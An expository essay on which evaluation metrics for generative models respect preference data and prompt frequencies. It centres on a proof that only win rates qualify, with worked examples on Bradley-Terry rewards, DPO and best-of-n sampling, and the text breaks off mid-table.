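# Which evaluation metrics for generative models respect both preference data and the prompt distribution

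## Pairwise comparison data and how win rate is computed from them

A generative model responds to a prompt with output such as text or an image. Most prompts have no single correct response. Two summaries of the same article can both be accurate, for example, but a reader may still find one more useful. Evaluators therefore often rely on pairwise comparisons, in which a rater sees one prompt and two responses and picks the better response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) noted in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such relative judgments are often easier to provide than expert-written answers.

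Pairwise comparison produces a table of prompts, response pairs and labels. The table contains no score for any model, and an evaluator could compute one in many ways. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, proved that under two conditions, win rates are the only family of scores that can measure a model's quality from these data alone, up to an increasing transformation of the preference probability. Their argument starts from how the data are generated.

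### The four parts of the data

Zhang and Ranganath treat each record in the table as a draw from four probability distributions. The prompt distribution, $p(x)$, gives how often each prompt $x$ occurs. The response distribution $p(y \mid x)$ gives how often the model being scored produces each possible response $y$ to that prompt, and $p(y_0 \mid x)$ gives the same for its opponent, which Zhang and Ranganath call the anchor. The preference probability, $p(y \succ y_0 \mid x)$, is the chance that a rater prefers $y$ to $y_0$ on prompt $x$. To create a record, the evaluator draws a prompt, draws a response from each competitor and asks a rater for a label, which is 1 if the rater prefers the model's response and 0 otherwise.

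The evaluator chooses the prompts and both competitors, but the preference probability comes from the raters. The evaluator can influence it only indirectly, by choosing whom to ask and what instructions to give. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines this probability as an average over people. Each person either prefers $y$ to $y_0$ or does not, and the randomness comes from which person the evaluator asks. On this definition, a preference probability of 0.9 means that nine people in ten would choose $y$. The data contain only individual choices, so the probability is not observed directly.

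For example, OpenAI's evaluation of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model, used prompts mainly from customers who had tried OpenAI's models on its Playground web page (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Among the prompts that labelers sorted by use, 45.6% called for open-ended generation, 12.4% were open questions and 4.2% called for a summary. The team usually compared each model's outputs with those of a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that it had fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. It chose this baseline because its performance was near the middle of the models tested. About 40 contractors supplied the labels.

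A model's win rate depends on its opponent. The largest InstructGPT model beat plain GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of direct comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples.

Two contractors gave the same label only 72.6% of the time, as would happen if raters split about 84 to 16 on every pair of responses. Preference probabilities well away from 0 and 1 are therefore common, and a score has to handle them sensibly.

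The evaluator has less control on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, because visitors write the prompts and so determine the prompt distribution. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), its developers' paper on the site, describes it as a platform for crowdsourced pairwise preferences. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), after a visitor enters a prompt, the platform draws two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor votes (A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad) and only then learns the models' names.

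*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports that the Arena data contained 1,374,996 comparisons among 129 models as of September 2024, of which 20.4% were ties. The four-part description can't represent a tie because its label is either 0 or 1. A common fix is to count a tie as half a win and half a loss.

Both responses in a pair often come from the same model. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a common design, and Zhang and Ranganath report the same of existing open-source preference datasets. Such a dataset records which of two responses from one model raters preferred, and it may well contain no responses from the model that someone later wants to score.

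### The win rate formula

The win rate is the preference probability averaged over the three things that the evaluator chooses:

$$\text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim p(y_0 \mid x)} \big[\, p(y \succ y_0 \mid x) \,\big]$$

Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average weighted by the distribution in its subscript. A prompt that makes up 2% of the prompt distribution gets 2% of the weight, and a response that the model gives to a prompt half the time gets half the weight in that prompt's average.

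Azar and colleagues call this quantity the total preference of one model to another. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives nearly the same formula as above for comparing two versions of Google's Gemma model on 900 Arena prompts. Schweisthal and colleagues write $W(\rho)$ for the win rate against opponent $\rho$, which makes explicit that every win rate is defined relative to an opponent.

The evaluator estimates the average by sampling prompts, generating one response from each competitor, collecting a label for each pair and reporting the share of pairs that the model won. With one independent label on each of 900 prompts, a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points.

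The appendix of Zhang and Ranganath includes a small example with one prompt and three possible responses, a, b and c. Raters prefer a to b with probability 0.9, b to c with probability 0.6, and a to c with probability about 0.93. The opponent gives a with probability 0.1, b with probability 0.5 and c with probability 0.4. When both sides give the same response, each wins half the time.

Take response a first. Against this opponent it meets another a one time in ten and wins half of those meetings, it meets b half the time and wins 90%, and it meets c the rest of the time and wins 93%. Its chance of winning is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.93, or 0.87. The other two responses work the same way:

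| Model's response | Against a (frequency 0.1) | Against b (frequency 0.5) | Against c (frequency 0.4) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| b | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

A model that gives a with frequency 0.6, b with 0.07 and c with 0.33 has a win rate of 0.6 × 0.87 + 0.07 × 0.50 + 0.33 × 0.41 ≈ 0.69.

For comparison, the opponent's win rate against itself is exactly 0.5, as it is for any model. A model that always gave response a would get 0.87, which is the maximum here because the opponent sometimes gives a good response too. Schweisthal and colleagues study best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest score under some scoring function. If we draw two responses from the opponent and keep the one that raters tend to prefer, the response frequencies become 0.19,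 0.65 and 0.16, and the win rate over the original opponent is 0.56.

With more than one prompt, the overall win rate is the average of the per-prompt win rates, weighted by how often each prompt occurs. Suppose the model wins 69% of the time on this prompt and 40% of the time on a second prompt that occurs three times as often. The overall win rate is then 0.25 × 0.69 + 0.75 × 0.40, or about 0.47.

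### The Bradley-Terry model

The figure of 0.93 for a over c was not a free choice in the example. It follows from the other two probabilities under the Bradley-Terry model, the most widely used assumption about preference data. It gives every response to a prompt a single number $r(x, y)$, its reward, and sets

$$p(y \succ y_0 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y_0)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

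where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only differences between rewards matter, so one can add the same constant to every reward on a prompt without changing any preference probability. If c has reward 0 in the example, then b has reward 0.41 and a has 2.60.

Under this assumption, odds multiply along a chain. Raters prefer a to b at odds of 9 to 1 and b to c at odds of 3 to 2, so the odds that they prefer a to c are 27 to 2, a probability of 0.93. But real raters might prefer a to c only 80% of the time, or even prefer c to a, and then no set of rewards reproduces all three probabilities. The win rate does not depend on the assumption, as Schweisthal and colleagues point out, because its formula uses the preference probabilities directly. With 0.80 in place of 0.93, the model above has a win rate of 0.67.

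Three training methods build on the same comparisons, and several scores in common use are by-products of them.

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a scalar reward $r(x, y)$. Developers fit it to comparison data by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt.

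In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the generative model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the generative model towards answers with higher reward. A penalty weighted by β keeps the generative model's response probabilities close to those of a fixed reference model, usually the model that training started from.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. They showed that the best solution of the RLHF problem determines the rewards, up to a constant for each prompt, as $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, where $\pi$ is the trained model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. They call this quantity the implicit reward, and DPO trains the model by substituting it for $r$ in the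 reward model's loss.

With the opponent as the reference and β equal to 1, the example model's implicit rewards are 1.79 for a, −1.97 for b and −0.19 for c. Each reward measures how far the model has raised or lowered the probability of that response relative to the opponent.

### Scores in use

Researchers and leaderboard operators compute at least eight kinds of score from comparison data:

- Win rate is the preference probability averaged over prompts, the model's responses and the opponent's responses.
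- Average reward is the mean reward of the responses that the model generates, usually according to a reward model. In the example it is 1.59, with the reward of c at zero.
- Ranking accuracy is the share of stored pairs (responses that somebody collected and labelled in advance) in which the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other one.
- Implicit reward accuracy is the share of stored pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward.
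- DPO loss is the average of $-\log \sigma$ of the difference in implicit reward between the preferred response and the other one, usually over stored pairs. Lower is better.
- Elo rating, which comes from chess, is one number per model that rises after a win and falls after a loss, by more when the result was unexpected. Chatbot Arena has computed its model ratings with both Elo and Bradley-Terry methods, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).
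- Length-corrected win rate, from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), is a win rate with an adjustment for the tendency of a judge model, a language model that supplies the labels, to favour long answers. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the computation, a logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length.
- Game-theoretic rating treats the choice of a model or a response as a move in a game with win rates as payoffs, and scores each one against the game's equilibrium. A related idea is the von Neumann winner, a model that wins at least half the time on average against every other model.

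## The two conditions and the proof that only win rates meet them

The scores listed above can rank two models differently, so an evaluator needs a reason to choose one score over another. In Definition 3.2 of their paper, Zhang and Ranganath set two conditions for a score computed from comparison data. It should follow the raters' preferences (preference-consistency), and it should weight them by how often the prompts and responses occur (prevalence-consistency). According to their Proposition 3.3, a score meets both conditions only if it is an h-win rate, which is a win rate computed after applying some increasing function $h$ to every preference probability. The ordinary win rate is the case where $h$ leaves the probability unchanged.

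### The two conditions

A score $S(p, \pi, \rho)$ assigns a number to each evaluation. Here $p$ is the prompt distribution, $\pi$ gives the model's response frequencies on each prompt, and $\rho$ gives the opponent's. The raters' preference probabilities are fixed.

Preference-consistency concerns the smallest possible evaluation: a single prompt $x$, a model that always answers $y$ and an opponent that always answers $y_0$. The only thing left to measure is how often raters prefer $y$, and the score must be an increasing function of that probability:

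$$S(x, y, y_0) = h\big(p(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)$$

Average response length fails this condition. A long answer that 30% of raters prefer to the opponent's would score higher than a short answer that 80% prefer.

Prevalence-consistency extends the score from single comparisons to full evaluations. It has one part for the model's responses, one for the prompts and one for the opponent's responses. In each part, the score of a mixture must be the same mixture of the separate scores. For the model's responses, take two models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ and build a third that answers as $\pi_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and as $\pi_2$ otherwise. Then

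$$S(p,\ \alpha\pi_1 + (1-\alpha)\pi_2,\ \rho) = \alpha\, S(p, \pi_1, \rho) + (1-\alpha)\, S(p, \pi_2, \rho)$$

If $\pi_1$ scores 0.8 and $\pi_2$ scores 0.4, a model that answers like $\pi_1$ three quarters of the time and like $\pi_2$ the rest of the time must score 0.7. The other two parts have the same form, with the mixture in $p$ or in $\rho$.

The example with responses a, b and c from the previous section shows what goes wrong without each part. The three responses had win probabilities of 0.87, 0.50 and 0.41. A score that counted each distinct response once would average these to 0.59 for every model that ever gives all three, including the example model, which wins 69% of the time, and a copy of the opponent, which wins 50%.

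Ignoring prompt frequencies can move a model's win rate from below 50% to above it. The example model won 69% of the time on one prompt and 40% on another that was three times as common, for an overall win rate of 47%. Weighting the two prompts equally would give 55%.

A model that always gives a shows why the frequency of the opponent's responses matters. It wins 87% of the time against the original opponent, which gives a only one time in ten. Against a stronger opponent that gives a eight times in ten, and b and c once each, it wins 58%. A score that counted each of the opponent's distinct responses once would be 0.78 in both cases, so it would not reflect the opponent's improvement.

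### The proof

The proof assumes a score $S$ meets both conditions. It breaks a full evaluation into single comparisons, where preference-consistency determines the score, and then adds the results together.

Start with the prompts. A prompt distribution is a mixture of single prompts, each with weight $p(x)$, so the prompt part of prevalence-consistency gives

$$S(p, \pi, \rho) = \sum_x p(x)\, S(x, \pi, \rho)$$

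On any one prompt, the model's response distribution is in turn a mixture of single responses with weights $\pi(y \mid x)$, and the opponent's is a mixture with weights $\rho(y_0 \mid x)$. Splitting both gives

$$S(x, \pi, \rho) = \sum_y \sum_{y_0} \pi(y \mid x)\, \rho(y_0 \mid x)\, S(x, y, y_0)$$

Every term on the right now involves one prompt and one response on each side, where the score is $h$ of the preference probability. Substituting,

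$$S(p, \pi, \rho) = \sum_x \sum_y \sum_{y_0} p(x)\, \pi(y \mid x)\, \rho(y_0 \mid x)\; h\big(p(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)$$

This is the h-win rate. For the one-prompt example the sum has nine terms, and with $h$ left out it gives 0.69 again.

The definition above mixes two distributions at a time, but applying it repeatedly handles any finite number. Suppose responses a, b and c have frequencies 0.6, 0.07 and 0.33. The first step splits the distribution into a, with weight 0.6, and a mixture of b and c, with weight 0.4. The second step splits that mixture into b and c in the ratio 7 to 33.

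Conversely, every h-win rate meets both conditions. It is preference-consistent because, with one prompt and one response on each side, the triple sum has a single term, $h$ of the preference probability. It is also prevalence-consistent, because the sum is linear in each distribution when the other two are fixed. Replacing $\pi$ by $\alpha\pi_1 + (1-\alpha)\pi_2$ gives $\alpha$ times the sum for $\pi_1$ plus $1-\alpha$ times the sum for $\pi_2$, and the same holds for $p$ and $\rho$.

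The position of $h$ matters. It has to act on each preference probability before any averaging. If an evaluator applies a function $f$ that is not a straight line after some of the averaging, the score still follows preferences on single comparisons, but it fails at least one part of prevalence-consistency:

| Where $f$ acts | Score | Parts that fail |
|---|---|---|
| On each preference probability | $\mathbb{E}_x \mathbb{E}_y \mathbb{E}_{y_0}\, f(p)$ | None |
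| After averaging over the opponent's responses | $\mathbb{E}_x \mathbb{E}_y\, f(\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\, p)$ | Opponent responses |
| After averaging over both sides' responses | $\mathbb{E}_x\, f(\mathbb{E}_y \mathbb{E}_{y_0}\, p)$ | Opponent responses, model responses |
| On the overall win rate | $f(\mathbb{E}_x \mathbb{E}_y \mathbb{E}_{y_0}\, p)$ | All three |

(In the table, $p$ is short for the preference probability.)

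For example, suppose an evaluator computes a win rate for each prompt, converts it to log odds and averages the results across prompts. On one prompt, a response that wins 90% of the time has log odds of 2.20, and one that wins 50% of the time has log odds of 0. Under the model-response part, a model that gives each response half the time should score 1.10 on that prompt. But its win rate is 0.70, so it scores 0.85.

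The metric in the last row of the table, the log odds of the overall win rate, fails less seriously. If every model faces the same prompts and the same opponent, it ranks the models exactly as the win rate does. Prevalence-consistency still excludes it because that condition constrains a metric's values as well as the ranking.

### Premises left implicit

The proof also depends on some premises that are easy to miss.

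After the split by prompts, the term $S(x, \pi, \rho)$ still contains the whole model $\pi$, including its behaviour on prompts other than $x$. The next step is to assume that only the responses to $x$ matter. This follows if the score depends only on the distribution of records in the data, because responses to a prompt that never occurs leave no records. However, an evaluator then can't reward a model for giving the same answer to two paraphrases of a question, because that consistency is a property of two prompts together and no average of separate per-prompt scores can measure it.

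A model might give its best response 90% of the time on one prompt and 20% on another, so no single mixture weight $\alpha$ describes both. Zhang and Ranganath's proof therefore uses weights that differ from prompt to prompt. Splitting the prompts first, as above, has the same effect.

A stronger premise is that one function $h$ serves every prompt and every pair of responses. One could instead require only that the score rise with the preference probability on each prompt separately. The same proof would then give

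$$\sum_x \sum_y \sum_{y_0} p(x)\, \pi(y \mid x)\, \rho(y_0 \mid x)\; h_x\big(p(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)$$

with a different increasing function $h_x$ for each prompt. An evaluator could use this freedom to make a medical question count ten times as much as a request for a limerick. With a single $h$, a preference probability of 0.9 adds the same amount on both, apart from how often they occur. An evaluator who thinks that medical questions matter more has to put that into the prompt distribution.

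Finally, the proof covers only discrete distributions, in which individual responses have positive probability. This is hardly a restriction for text, because a language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum length has finitely many possible responses. The same is true of images with a fixed number of pixels and colours. But theorists often describe image and audio models by continuous densities, under which every individual response has probability zero, so there is no response with positive weight to split off.

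The result fails in that setting without a further condition. One counterexample is the win rate plus the share of the model's probability that is spread continuously, with no weight on any single response. The extra term is zero for a model that always gives one response, so the new score is preference-consistent. The extra term is also linear in mixtures, so the score is prevalence-consistent. Yet the score is not an h-win rate, because it gives every fully continuous model a bonus of 1. A continuity condition, under which models with nearly the same distribution get nearly the same score, would exclude such cases.

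### Averaging as an assumption

None of these gaps is very damaging, and an evaluator could close them by adding a sentence or two to the definition. A more basic objection is that the premises are already close to the conclusion. Prevalence-consistency requires the score of a mixture to be the weighted average of the separate scores. An evaluator who accepts that only has to decide what to average, and preference-consistency determines that.

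This requirement does not follow from the comparison data. The data contain the frequencies of prompts and responses, but a median and a 10th percentile use frequencies too. A weaker version of respect for prevalence would require only that the score not fall when a response becomes more common at the expense of one that raters like less. The win rate meets this version, but so do the median, the 10th percentile and even the worst case, so the weaker version does not single out win rates.

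If the evaluator wants to know the chance that the model wins a randomly drawn comparison, averaging needs no separate defence, because the win rate formula follows from the law of total probability. This assumes without argument that that chance is the thing to measure.

Economists have argued about the same step for decades. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that an agent whose choices between lotteries satisfy four axioms acts as if it assigned a number, a utility, to each outcome and ranked lotteries by their average utility. A lottery is a set of outcomes with probabilities, so a model's response distribution on one prompt is a lottery over responses. The averaging comes mainly from the independence axiom. Under this axiom, as Brandl and Brandt (2017) state it in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, an agent prefers lottery $p$ to lottery $q$ if and only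 if it prefers a coin toss between $p$ and a third lottery $r$ to a toss of the same coin between $q$ and $r$.

Prevalence-consistency implies independence. If $p$ scores higher than $q$, then half the score of $p$ plus half the score of $r$ exceeds half the score of $q$ plus half the score of $r$. The reverse does not hold, because ranking models by the log odds of their overall win rate satisfies independence, but the log odds are not prevalence-consistent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern began with rankings and derived numbers that are legitimate to average, whereas Zhang and Ranganath begin with numbers and assume that averaging them is legitimate. Even so, von Neumann and Morgenstern thought readers might find their axioms too strong, and remarked that they had practically defined utility as whatever it is legitimate to average.

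Independence is plausible because the outcomes of a coin toss exclude each other. If the coin lands on the side that gives $r$, the agent gets $r$ in both cases. If it lands on the other side, the agent gets $p$ or $q$, and the fact that it might have got $r$ should make no difference. The same reasoning applies to an assistant that gives each user one answer. A user who gets a good answer isn't harmed by the bad one the model would have given on another draw. I think this is the best argument for prevalence-consistency, but it depends on each user getting just one response.

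People's actual choices often violate independence, and Brandl and Brandt give the Allais paradox as perhaps the most famous example. Many people prefer a certain \$1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. The two choices differ only in an 89% share of cases where both options pay the same amount, which is \$1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers the certain \$1 million to also prefer the 11% chance of \$1 million. A company that would pay extra for a guarantee of no bad answers has a similar attitude to risk, and a win rate cannot represent it.

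### Win rate without independence

In 1982, the decision theorist Peter Fishburn proposed a theory that gives up transitivity as well as independence. Transitivity requires an agent who prefers $p$ to $q$ and $q$ to $r$ to prefer $p$ to $r$. Fishburn's theory assigns a number $\phi(p, q)$ to each pair of lotteries, and the agent prefers $p$ to $q$ when the number is positive. The function $\phi$ is skew-symmetric, meaning $\phi(p, q) = -\phi(q, p)$, and bilinear, meaning linear in each lottery separately. Expected utility is the special case $\phi(p, q) = u(p) - u(q)$, as *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) explains.

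*Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015) points out that a bilinear $\phi$ is completely determined by its values for lotteries with a single certain outcome. The proof of Proposition 3.3 uses the same step when it splits both response distributions.

With the prompts fixed, one model's win rate against another, minus one half, is a function of Fishburn's kind. It changes sign when the models swap places, because one model's wins are the other's losses, and it is linear in each model's response distribution.

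The win rate against a fixed opponent is also an expected utility, where the utility of a response is its chance of beating that opponent. Scores against a common opponent therefore always produce a consistent ranking, but direct matches between models can form a cycle. Suppose raters agree on the quality of nine responses, numbered from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and each of three models gives three of them equally often. The first model gives 2, 4 and 9, the second gives 1, 6 and 8, and the third gives 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second in five of nine possible pairings, the second beats the third in five of nine, and the third beats the first in five of nine.

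Brandl and Brandt make what amounts to a separate argument for the win rate. They study how a group should compare lotteries when its members disagree. They keep two of the economist Kenneth Arrow's axioms for group decisions. One is Pareto optimality, which requires the group to follow any preference its members share. The other is independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the group's comparison of some options depends only on how its members compare those options. They also require that every member count equally and that preferences over lotteries be continuous, be convex, and satisfy a mild symmetry condition. Convexity means roughly that an agent who prefers $p$ to both $q$ and $r$ also prefers $p$ to any mixture of $q$ and $r$.

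If members may rank the outcomes in any order, exactly one rule meets all of these requirements. It compares two lotteries by drawing one outcome from each and picking a member at random. The group prefers the lottery that is more likely to supply the outcome this member prefers. When the outcomes are responses and the members are raters, one model beats another on a prompt if its win rate against the other is above one half.

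They illustrate the rule with 100 delegates who rank four budget proposals, A to D. Seventy prefer A to B, 55 prefer B to C and 55 prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. A lottery that picks A or C with equal probability has a win rate of 0.575 against B, the average of A's 0.70 and C's 0.45. The theory also guarantees that at least one lottery loses to no other. In this example, that lottery picks A and B with probability one sixth each and C with probability two thirds.

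Brandl and Brandt derive linearity from conditions on choices instead of assuming that the score of a mixture is an average, so their result makes the win rate look less arbitrary than Proposition 3.3 does on its own. However, it applies to direct comparisons between two lotteries, not to numerical scores against a fixed opponent. It also relies on convexity. They acknowledge that, in the budget example, their assumptions rule out departments whose spending is worth more in combination than apart. Responses can also complement each other, and several of the scores that prevalence-consistency excludes are attempts to measure this.

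### Worst-case, quantile and diversity scores

A worst-case score is the lowest preference probability of any response a model gives. Suppose a model almost always gives a response that wins 90% of the time, but once in a million draws gives one that wins 10% of the time. Its worst-case score is 0.1, the same as for a model that gives the bad response every time. The score doesn't depend on how often a model gives each response, which is what prevalence-consistency is meant to rule out.

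Dropping them makes sense for some purposes. If an attacker can query a model as often as they like and needs only one harmful answer, the rarity of that answer gives little protection. An average over ordinary use would hardly change if the model developed this weakness.

Quantile scores keep some of the frequency information. The 10th percentile of the preference probability is the level that about nine in ten of the model's responses reach or exceed. For the same two responses, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the 10th percentile is 0.9 if the bad one makes up 5% of the model's output and 0.1 if it makes up 15%. The win rate falls only from 0.86 to 0.78. A quantile therefore suits an evaluator with a fixed tolerance for failures, such as one whose contract allows one bad answer in ten. It is a poor summary for anyone else, because a small change in frequency near the cutoff can shift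 it a lot, while changes elsewhere don't affect it.

Diversity scores fail for a different reason. A common one is entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a model's responses are. A model that always gives response a has zero entropy, as does a model that always gives b, but a model that chooses between them with equal probability has an entropy of one bit. Prevalence-consistency would require that entropy to be zero as well. Entropy also fails preference-consistency, because two models that each always give a single response both score zero, whichever response the raters prefer.

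An evaluator might try to fix this by adding a small multiple of the entropy to the win rate. The combined score is preference-consistent because the entropy term is zero for single responses, so only the averaging condition excludes it. Whether that is a good reason to exclude it depends on how the model is used. Variety across responses helps a novelist who asks for ten plot ideas, but not a reader who asks once for a poem.

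### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is the hardest case for the averaging assumption, because developers use it routinely and it can reverse a ranking by win rate. Suppose the opponent always gives the same response to a prompt. Every response from model A beats it with probability 0.55. Half of model B's responses beat it with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, so B's win rate is 0.50 and A is better on single samples.

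Now suppose that each model draws four responses and a selector keeps the best. A still wins 55% of the time, because its four responses are identical. B ends up with the bad response only if all four draws are bad, which happens one time in sixteen. Its win rate is $0.9 \times 15/16 + 0.1 \times 1/16$, or 0.85. If the selector keeps the worst response, B's win rate falls by as much as it rose:

| Responses drawn | Model A | Model B, best kept | Model B, worst kept |
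|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Two draws are enough to put B ahead. This can't be inferred from the single-sample win rate, which depends only on the average of 0.9 and 0.1, not on the spread between them.

The argument for independence fails under best-of-n sampling. It assumes that only one of the model's possible responses occurs at a time, but best-of-n sampling draws several, and a good one makes the bad ones harmless.

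Convexity fails too, so Brandl and Brandt's conditions don't avoid the problem. Suppose there are two equally common prompts. One specialist model always gives the 0.9 response on the first prompt and the 0.1 response on the second, and another does the reverse. Each scores 0.50 however many responses it draws, so model A beats both. But a model that picks one of the specialists at random for each draw behaves like B on each prompt, so with best-of-four sampling it scores 0.85 and beats A.

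In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) based a training method on this mismatch. They describe any way of producing a final answer from a model as a map $\mathcal{T}$ from one response distribution to another. Ordinary sampling leaves the distribution as it is, and best-of-n sampling shifts it towards responses with high reward. The standard win rate compares single samples from two models, while their inference-time win rate compares samples after applying $\mathcal{T}$ to both models.

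For best-of-n sampling the map has a simple form. Let $C(x, y)$ be the chance that response $y$ has a higher reward than a fresh sample from the same model. If ties never happen, then

$$\text{BoN}(y \mid x) = n \cdot \pi(y \mid x) \cdot C(x, y)^{\,n-1}$$

Any of the $n$ draws could be $y$, and $y$ is selected only if the other $n-1$ draws all have lower rewards. For worst-of-n sampling, $1 - C$ replaces $C$. The formula also shows why prevalence-consistency fails. Since $C$ is an average over the model's responses, the final distribution contains products of $n$ of the model's response probabilities, and it is linear in them only when $n$ is 1.

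Balashankar and colleagues train a model by reinforcement learning on a transformed version of $C$, computed for the starting model. They compared transformations by the win rate each achieves for a given amount of drift from that model. In their calculations for best-of-four, the transformations known to be optimal or nearly optimal for the standard win rate were not the best. The exponential $e^{10C}$, which gives extra weight to the highest values of $C$, did almost as well as a transformation they had optimized for best-of-four. For worst-of-four, the near-optimal exponential emphasizes the lowest values. They concluded that the standard win rate is not enough on its own when developers use such procedures.

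These exponentials look like h-win rates but are not. $C$ is already an average over the responses of the starting model, which is also the opponent in their evaluations. The exponential is therefore applied after this average, as in the second row of the table above, and violates the opponent part of prevalence-consistency.

They also tested the method on versions of Google's PaLM 2 language model, with $n = 4$. Compared with the best existing method, best-of-four win rates were up to 3 percentage points higher on a dataset of requests for help and up to 8 points higher on summaries of Reddit posts. On a dataset about avoiding harmful answers, worst-of-four win rates were up to 5 points higher. Worst-of-n is a reasonable stand-in for an attacker who retries a prompt until the model produces something harmful. A larger PaLM 2 model supplied the preferences in every test and agreed with human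 labels only about 77% of the time, so the gains are modest evidence about what people would prefer. The calculations support the same conclusion and do not depend on any judge.

### Treating best-of-n as a different model

A defender of the theorem can reply that best-of-n sampling doesn't break the conditions. Model B with a four-way selector, or B4, has its own response distribution. It gives the good response 15 times in 16 and the bad one the rest of the time. Its ordinary win rate is 0.85, and if an evaluator mixes B4 with another finished system, the mixture's win rate is the average that prevalence-consistency requires. Balashankar and colleagues' inference-time win rate is an ordinary win rate between two such systems.

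Other recent work treats best-of-n the same way. Schweisthal and colleagues define it as a separate policy for each $n$ and estimate each policy's value. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, ask whether best-of-n is a good way to use an imperfect reward model. Earlier theoretical work had judged it by the average true reward of the selected response and found it suboptimal. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal when judged by win rate, under mild conditions on the model and the reward model, while the earlier alternatives are not. Win rate therefore remains useful for evaluating best-of-n, even though best-of-n had seemed to be a difficult case for it.

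I think the reply is correct, but it is a substantial concession, because the theorem now applies to finished systems, including the selector and the number of draws. The underlying model's win rate on single samples is still a valid score for single-sample use, but it does not show which model a developer should build on. In the example, a developer who chose A for its higher win rate and then added a four-way selector would have picked the wrong model.

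The selector can also change the outcome. The 0.85 for B4 assumes that the selector always recognizes the better response. A selector that chose at random would leave B at 0.50. Schweisthal and colleagues tested an imperfect selector, a reward model, on responses from three language models to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They used 512 stored responses to each of 1,319 test problems. As $n$ grew, the reward of the selected response kept rising, but the share of correct answers could peak and then fall. An evaluator therefore has to score each combination of model, selector and $n$ separately.

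The same reply applies to some of the other excluded scores. Worst-of-n is the win rate of a system that an attacker operates. For the novelist who wants ten plot ideas, raters could compare whole lists as single responses, and a varied list would win if they value variety. This would require new data, because preferences between single ideas don't determine preferences between lists.

Quantiles and worst cases across prompts are harder to express as win rates, because the evaluator would have to put all the weight on the prompts where a particular model does badly. Those prompts differ from model to model, so two models would be scored on different prompt distributions, and a difference between their scores could come from the prompts as much as from the responses.

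As of October 2026, no published reply appears to dispute Proposition 3.3 directly. The work on best-of-n sampling limits what an evaluator can infer from the proof but does not invalidate it. The evaluator has to decide what counts as a response and what counts as the model before using the theorem to select a score.

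## Transforming the preference probability

Proposition 3.3 does not specify which increasing function $h$ to apply to each preference probability before averaging. Work on language models commonly uses the identity, $h(p) = p$, which gives the ordinary win rate; the logarithm, $h(p) = \log p$; or the logit, $h(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the odds. All three meet both conditions if no preference probability is 0 or 1, but they can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

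### What each function emphasizes

The slope of $h$ determines how much a small improvement adds to the score. It is 1 for the identity, $1/p$ for log and $1/(p(1-p))$ for logit:

| Preference probability | Identity | Log | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 101 |

Multiplying $h$ by a positive constant doesn't change any ranking, so only comparisons within a column matter. The identity weights a percentage point equally everywhere. Log gives it about 20 times as much weight for a response that nearly always loses as for one that nearly always wins. Logit gives extra weight to percentage points near both ends of the scale.

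Suppose two prompts are equally common and the opponent has one fixed response to each. Raters prefer model A's response to the opponent's with probability 0.99 on one prompt and 0.05 on the other, and they prefer model B's with probability 0.55 on both.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Win rate | Log-win rate | Logit-win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.52 | −1.50 | 0.83 |
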